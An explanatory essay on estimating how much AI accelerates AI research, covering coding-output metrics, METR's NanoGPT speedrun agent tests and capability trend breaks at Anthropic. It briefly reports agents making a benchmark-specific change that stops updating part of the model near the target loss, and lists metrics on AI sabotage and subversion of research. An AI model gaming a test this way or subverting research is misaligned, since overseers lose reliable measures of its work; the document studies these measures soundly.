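Some work that looks unnecessary is quite valuable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes clearly helped, but Anthropic would very likely not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

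### Coding because it is fun

Kwa's argument also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. They may instead code more because working with AI is fun or convenient, or because their company encourages it.

Suppose a researcher splits a 40-hour week evenly between coding and other work. AI then makes coding 5 times as fast, and the researcher enjoys it so much that they start coding 32 hours a week. Code output rises eightfold (5 × 32/20), while output from other work falls to 40 percent of its old level. With σ at 1, the uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.4, or 1.8. Keeping the old schedule would have given a higher uplift of 2.2, with only 5 times as much code. An analyst who saw the eightfold output and assumed that the researcher used their time well would estimate an uplift of 2.8.

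Kwa thinks this error probably grows as AI gets more useful, whereas the effect of wordiness is closer to a constant factor. The next table puts several versions of the estimate on a common scale, using Greenblatt's formulas.

| Assumption about the eightfold increase | Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code is equally useful | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more | 2.3–2.7 | 1.6–1.7 | 1.4–1.5 |
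| The same, with code 1.83 times as wordy | 1.8–2.1 | 1.4–1.5 | 1.3 |
| No split by stakes, but code is 1.83 times as wordy and half of it is worth a tenth as much | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimate. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If it makes other work even 1.3 times as fast, the first estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Code output was also still growing, and may have passed 10 times its old level by the end of June.

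Two other problems seem less serious to Kwa. AI might hugely speed up a small amount of low-stakes coding and almost nothing else, but Anthropic's staff now write very little code of any kind by hand. The number of contributors could also have changed, since Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If occasional contributors had stopped coding, the average per contributor would rise without anyone working faster.

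Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and some colleagues at METR disagreed. An uplift above 2 seems more likely than not, but moderate amounts of wordiness and low-value code would together bring the estimate below 2. OpenAI's records add to the doubt, because the same method gives 2.8 there too if code output per contributor has also risen about eightfold, while OpenAI's staff valued their agents at no more than a 1.67-fold increase in headcount.

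### A larger model or a feedback loop

The blogger nostalgebraist objects that counts like these may reflect a larger model instead of a feedback loop. In a feedback loop, AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which improve the next model, which then helps them more. But a company can also get a more useful model by spending more on training. Anthropic's code output per person more than doubled in the quarter when staff began using Mythos Preview, which reportedly belonged to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's previous ones.

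The objection leaves the estimate of current uplift unchanged, because a model that makes Ana's colleagues 2.5 times as productive does so whatever went into making it, but it weakens the case for extending the trend. If the jump came from a one-time increase in size, output should level off until the company can afford another. Code output per person rose by a further 38 percent in the next quarter, which could mean that the models kept improving or that people were still learning to use the one they had. To separate these explanations, a company could measure how much output rises when staff switch between models trained with similar amounts of compute.

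### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed a broader record than lines of code, with three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent,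 and did none of it fully autonomously.

The index weights tasks by human working time. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took people no time, and AI gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.35. But people still supervise the tasks Claude leads, and AI also helps with most of the others, so the actual speedup could be lower or much higher. The index is better suited to showing how quickly AI is taking on more responsibility, though this too depends on Claude's ratings of its own role.

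### Which metrics describe progress

Chan and colleagues sort their 14 proposed metrics by whether each one tracks the extent of automation, the rate of AI progress, or oversight of AI research.

| Metric | Automation | Progress | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on tests of AI research tasks | Yes | Yes | |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people, and both together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Tests of whether overseers catch sabotage by AI | | | Yes |
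| 4. Tests for misaligned behavior | | | Yes |
| 5. Fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Yes | Yes | |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Yes | | Yes |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Yes | | Yes |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced research work | | | Yes |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | | | Yes |
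| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12. How the company divides its compute | Yes | | |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Yes | | |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Yes | | Yes |

Only metric 5 tracks progress directly. The tests, trials and surveys mainly serve to compare safety research with capabilities research, for instance in whether AI helps one more than the other. Headcount is even more indirect. Useful AI tools could widen the gap between the best researchers and the rest, which would be a sign of the tools' effect.

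The spending metrics can rise for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Compute's share of spending rises when a company gives its researchers more agents, but also when it pays for a larger training run. OpenAI's agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so heavy use of agents can leave researchers with less compute for experiments. The progress multiplier holds experiment compute fixed, so an analyst would have to correct for any reduction.

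Metric 8, which covers how researchers spend their time, would be the most useful addition for estimates like Kwa's. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring this with automatic tracking software, though that would raise privacy concerns. If coding takes up about the same share of researchers' time as it did before AI, σ is close to 1. A large change in that share would point to a higher or lower value, depending on the direction of the change. The result depends much more on the old share than on the current one, and estimating the old share would require calendars and work logs from before the tools arrived.

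## Timing AI on research results already achieved

Evaluators can have AI repeat research that people have already done, which avoids opinions and refusals. They pick a past advance, estimate how many hours people spent on it, give an AI agent the same starting point, and measure how long the agent takes to get as far. If people needed 20 hours and the agent needs 5, the ratio of human time to agent time is 4.

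That ratio is the task speedup for a researcher who hands over the whole task and spends no time briefing the agent or checking its work. By Amdahl's law, if such tasks used to fill 30 percent of researchers' time and AI didn't help with the rest, a ratio of 4 would mean an uplift of only 1.29. Evaluators can also calculate the ratio in dollars, which lets them include the cost of the chips that an agent uses for its experiments.

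The measured speedup depends on the size of the advance. On AI research tasks, agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts under short time limits but worse under long ones, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). An agent may find a few easy improvements within minutes and then get stuck. Such an agent would look much faster than a person on a small advance but never reach a large one.

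### The NanoGPT speedrun

The main public test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't trained on, falls to 3.28. Contestants can change the model's design, the training method and the low-level code.

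Every record has a date and public code, so anyone can start an agent from any record in the history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times as fast, and new inventions another 1.6 times. One of these inventions was the Muon optimizer, which changes how training adjusts the model's parameters. Developers later used it in far larger models such as Kimi K2.

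Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR considered all four real improvements but none of them deep. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Recent human records were not much deeper, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas. They don't give a speedup ratio either, because there is no public information on the agents' failed attempts, the compute they used, or how much people steered them.

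### What people spend on a 1 percent improvement

In July, METR (2026) estimated the human side of the ratio by interviewing two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. The contributors remembered spending 142 hours on these records, or about 14 hours per 1 percent of speedup.

METR also had an AI judge estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion. For records since January 2025, the judge estimated 10 hours per 1 percent. It estimated only about 7 hours for a record that had taken its contributor 40, because most of that time went into reading and experiments that led to a small change in the code. METR multiplied the judge's estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' figures and settled on 16 hours per 1 percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

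This estimate could easily be too low. One contributor had also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of 18 records. The six records in the interviews took an average of 24 hours each, so counting such background time could double the estimated human time and make the agents look better by comparison.

### Agents with a $10,000 budget

METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from record 78 (March 2026), which trains the model in about 86 seconds. Each run could use 32 H100s and cost up to $10,000 in chips and model fees over five days.

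Training times and losses vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that only look faster. METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, but Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 had made it about 1 percent faster.

At METR's price, people would have charged $3,750 for a 1.5 percent improvement. Opus 4.8 was 2.7 times as expensive if it spent its full $10,000, but most of its gain came in the first third of that budget. METR therefore summarizes the result with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is usually the better value below the horizon and the person above it. For Opus 4.8 the horizon is $3,300, which buys a 1.32 percent improvement from either.

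The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human cost tenfold raises the horizon for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, so the exact figure doesn't mean much.

The size of the improvement is more informative. At 16 hours of work per 1 percent improvement, Opus 4.8 saved people about 24 hours, while METR estimates that all the records up to April 2026 took 1,650 hours. If agents can make an improvement of this size only once, they save less than 2 percent of the labor. That corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 1.02, which by Greenblatt's formulas speeds up overall AI progress by less than 1 percent.

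Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 for Anthropic in the same month. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR tested agents working alone and Kwa estimated how much people gain from working with them. A contributor who comes up with the ideas and leaves the coding and testing to an agent might be far faster than either the person or the agent alone. METR's November pilot, in which people and agents worked together on a fine-tuning script, is closer to how researchers use AI.

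METR's setup also made the agents look worse than necessary. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of most runs' costs, and METR thinks the agents ran them inefficiently because they always had 32 chips available. Earlier AI agents had already helped with the code in record 78, so some of the easy improvements were gone.

Not all of the measured gain was useful. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that produced about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked a faster data loader that GPT-5.5 wrote after studying its training logs, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One rejected change stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which has little use outside the speedrun.

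### Reproducing one record at a time

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the same history into 19 separate tasks. In each one, an agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the next. The score is

share of speedup recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record was 300 seconds and the new one is 240, an agent that cuts the time to 276 seconds has recovered 40 percent of the speedup (24/60). An agent that makes the code slower scores below zero.

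Agents worked either without hints or with up to three kinds: pseudocode, a plain-language description, and a short paper explaining the change. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 percent with pseudocode and 46 percent with all three hints. But DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs.

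Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, 20 percent of the second, and none of the third. So an agent that reproduces single steps fairly well may still be unable to complete a longer line of research.

These results are for models from early 2025, and newer ones do much better on related tasks. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models without internet access on another track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600.

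| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

METR's July estimates are probably too low for the best current models, because Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's runs. But Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so these results are best cases. Fable 5 needed 8.7 days for its result and had closed only 41 percent of the gap after the first day. Prime Intellect also didn't estimate how many hours people had spent on those 690 steps, so the result can't be converted into a speedup.

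### Papers and bugs

PaperBench (2025) asks agents to replicate published machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent of early 2025 scored 21 percent. On a subset of the papers, it scored 27 percent and people scored 41 percent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no later scores, so PaperBench is little help in judging today's models.

*ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents the starting code of a published project and compares their results with the paper's. An agent running GPT-5 occasionally beat the paper's result. But many of its scores above 90 percent of the paper's result were still below the score of the older method in the starting code. Suppose the older method scores 80 and the paper's method scores 85. An agent that scores 78 reaches 92 percent of the paper's result, although it did worse than the older method. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the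 starting point.

AI companies can also test models on their own unpublished research. OpenAI uses 41 problems from its internal research experiments, mostly bugs, which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 78 percent of them. This is evidence that AI could save researchers a lot of time on debugging, though failed attempts and time spent checking the AI's work reduce the gain. The score is below OpenAI's threshold for its "High" risk level.

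### Solutions in the training data

The human solution may be in the model's training data. If so, the model can reproduce in minutes what took people weeks to find, and the ratio of human time to model time overstates how much faster the model would be than people on a new problem.

METR ran into this problem when it initially started its agents from record 12, a version from November 2024 that takes five minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with one from record 14. GPT-5.5 didn't mention the record history, but its changes closely resembled those in three later records. METR left these runs out of its analysis.

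OpenAI may have the same problem with its own NanoGPT test, in which an agent with a single H100 tries to speed up the training code. The GPT-5.6 system card links to the log of a November 2024 record that appears to be record 12, and it lists the best human solution as 72.38 percent faster than the starting time. That reduction would bring record 12's five minutes down to 83 seconds, which is close to the human record of spring 2026. If record 12 is the starting point, many of the solutions were public before the models finished training. GPT-6 Astra does better on the test than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a newer model may also have seen more of the answers.

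### Knowing that there is something to find

Evaluators choose past research that succeeded, so the agent never has to decide whether the problem is worth pursuing. This makes AI look faster than it would be in real research, even if the model has never seen the solution.

The contributors METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One record took 25 hours, of which about 20 went into finding the idea and at most 5 into tuning it. If an agent is given the idea and gets it working in an hour, the fair comparison is with the tuning time, which gives a ratio of at most 5, rather than 25 for the full 25 hours. Knowing about the answer also helped agents in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, where the best agent with hints recovered more than twice as much of the speedup as any agent without them.

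Withholding the hints removes only part of this advantage. Unlike someone doing new research, Prime Intellect's agents knew that a better method existed, which is a good reason to keep looking after a hundred failures.

The company's earlier experiment tested originality more directly. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could read the human contributors' latest work. The Opus agent reached 2,930 steps when the human record was 2,990. But when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the starting code. People stepped in about 100 times over the two weeks, mostly to check what the agents were doing.

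### Cheap experiments on a small model

One attempt at the speedrun takes less than two minutes, so an agent can substitute many trials for good judgment. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's test. If each variant needed a day of training on the same machine, trying them one after another would take almost two years. Compute rarely limited the speedrun's contributors. One told METR that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute", whereas many researchers at AI companies report the opposite.

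A ratio that counts only labor hides this difference. At its horizon, Opus 4.8 matched $3,300 of human work. If experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of its costs up to that point, the model fees were $330 to $990. Counting only those fees, a person looks 3 to 10 times as expensive as the agent, but including the chips removes the agent's advantage. Prime Intellect's earlier agents used about 14,000 chip-hours to beat the human record by 60 steps. An AI company would have to take that compute from other experiments.

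The improvements may also fail to carry over to large models. The speedrun's maintainer thought the agents' changes were less useful for other models than typical human changes, so a ratio based on training time alone probably overstates the value of the agents' work. But a good idea can also help more at larger scale, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found for algorithmic innovations in general.

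### Working hours and calendar time

The dates in a public record show when people finished, but not how long they worked. Comparing AI with the speedrun's calendar time therefore counts the contributors' nights, holidays and day jobs as research time.

Prime Intellect describes another test, NanoGPT-Bench by the company Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. If they had recovered exactly 10 percent, their speed relative to people would depend on whether human time is counted in calendar days or hours worked. In calendar days, the agents would have made 15 days of progress in 2.7 days, which is 5.6 times as fast as people. To count hours worked, we can use METR's 1,650 hours over 23 months, which average about 72 hours a month for all contributors combined. At that rate, 10 percent of five months is 36 hours of work, and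 the agents took 65 hours, so they would have worked at about half the speed of one person.

METR avoids this error by asking about hours of work, although people may misremember them. The reported hours may also be lower than they would have been without AI, because contributors in 2025 and 2026 could already use AI coding assistants. If so, the comparison understates how much faster AI is than an unaided person.

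### Fairer tests

The simplest way to avoid contamination is to use results that appeared after the model's training data ends. Record 78 met this condition for all of METR's models except Opus 4.8. METR also asked the models about later records, and none of them, including Opus 4.8, showed knowledge of any. This is evidence against contamination but not conclusive, since a model might have learned a trick without being able to identify the record it came from.

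Newer starting points contain more work by AI agents, and if an earlier agent has already found the easy improvements, the next one will look less capable than it is. As more researchers rely on AI, it will also become harder to find recent advances that took only human labor.

Evaluators can use unpublished results instead. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the research questions of two unpublished papers, in what its authors call a shadow evaluation. One paper came out after the experiments, and the other was still unpublished when they reported their findings. The agents could not have seen either paper in training, but doing this for more than a few papers takes cooperative authors and careful timing.

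Even when a result has been kept secret, an agent asked to reproduce it has the advantage of working on a problem that is known to have a solution. To test the choice of ideas as well, a company could give an agent everything its researchers were considering on some past date, including the projects that later failed. The agent would decide what to try with a fixed amount of compute. The company could then compare the agent's progress with what its researchers achieved from the same list, using the hours they logged at the time. It could also check whether the improvements still worked on a larger model.

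## Breaks in capability trends

Analysts can also estimate the speedup from the models a company produces, without knowing how its researchers work. If AI assistance makes research faster, model capability should rise more quickly than it did before AI could help much. Analysts look for a trend break, a date after which capability rises at a different rate, and divide the later rate by the earlier one.

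This ratio equals the overall speedup from AI assistance only if nothing else that affects the pace changed at the same time.

### Turning many benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark is of little use for detecting breaks in capability trends, because models soon go from getting almost nothing right to getting almost everything right. A capability index combines many benchmarks, so analysts can compare models released years apart. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from public and internal benchmarks.

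Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose that a is 1 and that a model scores 88 percent on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0. Its capability is then 2, and we would expect it to score 27 percent on a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 3. A newer model that scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark has a capability of 3. The newer model is therefore 1 unit ahead, although the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

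Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, using the scores of many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because these two numbers are arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, and the scores don't imply that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

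Stretching the scale doesn't change the ratio of the slopes before and after a trend break, because it multiplies both slopes by the same factor. Todd heard that Anthropic had mistakenly set a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which made its newer models' scores too high. That affects comparisons with other companies' models, but not the ratio of Anthropic's own slopes.

### Measuring a break

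Suppose Ana's laboratory releases a model every six months, with these scores on a capability index:

| Release | Score |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 100 |
| July 2024 | 105 |
| January 2025 | 110 |
| July 2025 | 115 |
| January 2026 | 125 |
| July 2026 | 130 |

The score rises by 10 points a year up to July 2025. To estimate the later rate, we can start a second line at the July 2025 score and fit it to the two later models by least squares. Its slope is 16 points a year, so the laboratory seems to be improving 1.6 times as fast as before.

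But the laboratory gained only 5 points between January and July 2026, which is its old pace. Perhaps it made a single jump in January, for instance by training a larger model, and then continued at the old pace. In that case the next model, in January 2027, should score 135, whereas it should score about 139 if the slope really is steeper. The six scores so far aren't enough to tell which is right, because they fit a jump perfectly but measurement error could easily produce the same pattern around a steeper line.

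An analyst who has seen the data can also choose the break date that gives the most striking ratio. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI guarded against this by testing predictions. It took eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and fitted each to data on models released up to a given date. It checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the test.

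Epoch AI applied this to four measures of capability. On three of them, the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks and METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing), a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so the 2024 break was both a jump and a change of slope. Other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI didn't settle on a precise rate.

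A single straight line fitted best on the remaining measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without tools. Companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI could also have missed a break, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between releases and reached the same broad conclusions.

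### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough study of a trend break at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

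The data included scores for unreleased models, which outsiders don't normally see. METR could date these models by the day each became available to most employees. However, Brinsa notes that METR worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the models itself.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press), but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic could refuse requests for data, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

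Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders can check only the part of the case that rests on the AECI. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the argument, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

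### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about the difficulty of tasks within a benchmark.

That assumption can determine whether progress appears to have sped up. If a benchmark's tasks are evenly spread from easy to hard, going from 50 to 60 percent takes the same gain in capability as going from 80 to 90 percent. In Epoch AI's formula, most tasks are of middling difficulty and a few are very hard, so going from 80 to 90 percent takes twice the gain. If a company's models went from 50 to 60 percent in one year and from 80 to 90 percent in a later year, their progress was equally fast in both years under the first assumption, but twice as fast in the later year under Epoch AI's.

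When METR tried other assumptions about difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data alone give little reason to prefer 1.9 to many of the other values.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was and make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including their scores could distort the comparison, and 1.4 may be the worse estimate.

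METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the other indicators, which was in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

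The table uses Greenblatt's formulas to show how much the remaining uncertainty matters. It gives the progress multiplier and researcher uplift that each ratio would require if AI assistance had caused the whole acceleration and experiment compute had stayed on its previous trend.

| Ratio of slopes | Where it comes from | Progress multiplier | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.15 | 1.3 |
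| 1.4 | All developers' models | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | Main analysis | 2.35 | 4.7 |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 3.85 | 11.6 |

The uplift ranges from what METR's median survey respondent reported for March 2025 to nearly the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in their October polls. METR guesses that only about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, which would lower the uplift in every row.

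### A steeper slope or a single jump

Anthropic published its own estimates of the break in April 2026, in the system card for Mythos Preview. If the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it is placed at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3. The 67.4-point slope covers only about two months of progress and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score.

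At the time, a jump seemed a good explanation. Anthropic fitted a line through eight models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of the trend. But Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above it, which is within measurement error. It looked as though Anthropic had trained one unusually large model while its ordinary models improved at the old rate. Opus 4.7 came out too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview's help, though, so its score was poor evidence of whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research.

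Todd also thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely than a lasting acceleration. Outsiders had converted Mythos Preview's score to the ordinary ECI, where it was roughly on trend. A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that the conversion used Anthropic's own scores and only made them comparable with those of OpenAI's and Google's models. Mythos Preview could therefore be far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models without being ahead of the industry's trend, because Anthropic had been behind.

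A one-time jump and a steeper slope imply different rates of AI improvement now. If Anthropic gained 5.8 points in a single jump and otherwise kept to 13.6 points a year, it would gain 19.4 points in the year of the jump, 1.4 times the usual amount, and 13.6 again the following year. If the slope had steepened instead, it would keep gaining at the higher rate.

Later models are evidence against a one-time jump with no other change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz says that one can still argue for such a jump at Mythos from the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out. Anthropic's published estimates of the speedup went from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 includes newer internal models.

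The April figures allow a rough check of whether progress returned to its old pace. If Anthropic's models had improved by 28.8 points a year for the four and a half months or so from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and then at the old pace of 15.5 until October, their average since Opus 4.5 would have fallen to about 21 points a year. The later trend on METR's chart is still about 29. Anthropic may have revised the index between the two estimates, so the close match with April's 28.8 could be partly luck, but a return to the old pace should have been visible.

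A jump combined with a smaller change of slope is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. Leaving out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models, dprkay found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and their improvements take time to reach the next one. When dprkay allowed for these delays by starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the new slope was 1.69 times the old one.

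| Estimate | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, April 2026, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and then a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

dprkay found that the Opus models had recently improved by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These rates can't both last, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. Anthropic may be using Mythos to train Opus, which would let Opus catch up quickly for a while. Still, Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos trend line. If Mythos had scored well only because it was larger, we would expect Opus to stay further behind.

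So a steeper slope seems more likely than a jump alone, and if there was also a jump, the lasting change is probably smaller than 1.9. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently reached about 2 times. The chart can't confirm this, because fitting a third line to so few models would leave almost no data to test it with.

### Few models and a late choice of date

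Anthropic has released few leading models since March 2024, and the trend line in the Opus 4.7 system card is fitted to eight of them. A small change in the line noticeably changes the ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one. Anthropic's two April system cards give slopes of 15.7 and 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Dividing the recent slope of 29 points a year by these gives ratios of 1.8 and 2.1.

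Adding unreleased models helps less than adding the same number of unrelated models would. Two unreleased models on METR's chart each have the same date as a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay interprets each pair as two versions of one trained model. If so, an error that affects one version probably affects the other, and the pair provides little more evidence than a single data point.

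Choosing the break date after seeing the scores biases the ratio upward, because an analyst is most likely to notice a break just before a run of good results. Anthropic's choice between ratios of 1.86 and 4.3 shows how large the effect can be. This bias is less serious for a break in late 2025, because Anthropic had already tried that date in April, before most of the later models existed. Those models were a fair test of the steeper slope, and their scores stayed close to it.

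### A slow stretch beforehand

A ratio can also be high because the earlier rate was unusually low. The industry's best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which led the field at the time. The scores of Anthropic's models kept rising at their earlier rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled.

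nostalgebraist sees this later break in the ordinary ECI as well, so it isn't just a product of Anthropic's own index or of the unreleased models. But METR's baseline period, from March 2024 to October 2025, then falls mostly between OpenAI's acceleration and Anthropic's. If reasoning training simply paid off later at Anthropic, as nostalgebraist suspects, the company was making up for a delay.

The recent pace would look much less remarkable against a faster baseline. If Anthropic had been improving by 21 points a year before the break instead of about 15, the current 29 points a year would be only 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

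### Benchmarks that change with the models

Companies choose training data and methods partly based on benchmark results. If they do this more than they used to, scores rise faster than general ability. The risk is greater for an index that includes internal benchmarks, because the same company trains the models and chooses the tests. A constant amount of tuning would raise scores without affecting the ratio much.

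Outsiders also don't know exactly how the AECI differs from the ECI. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic gives more weight to coding and to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. He thinks mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's scale. An index that favors coding could show a larger acceleration simply because coding improved most. However, coding is more relevant to estimating the effect on AI research than most of what a general index contains.

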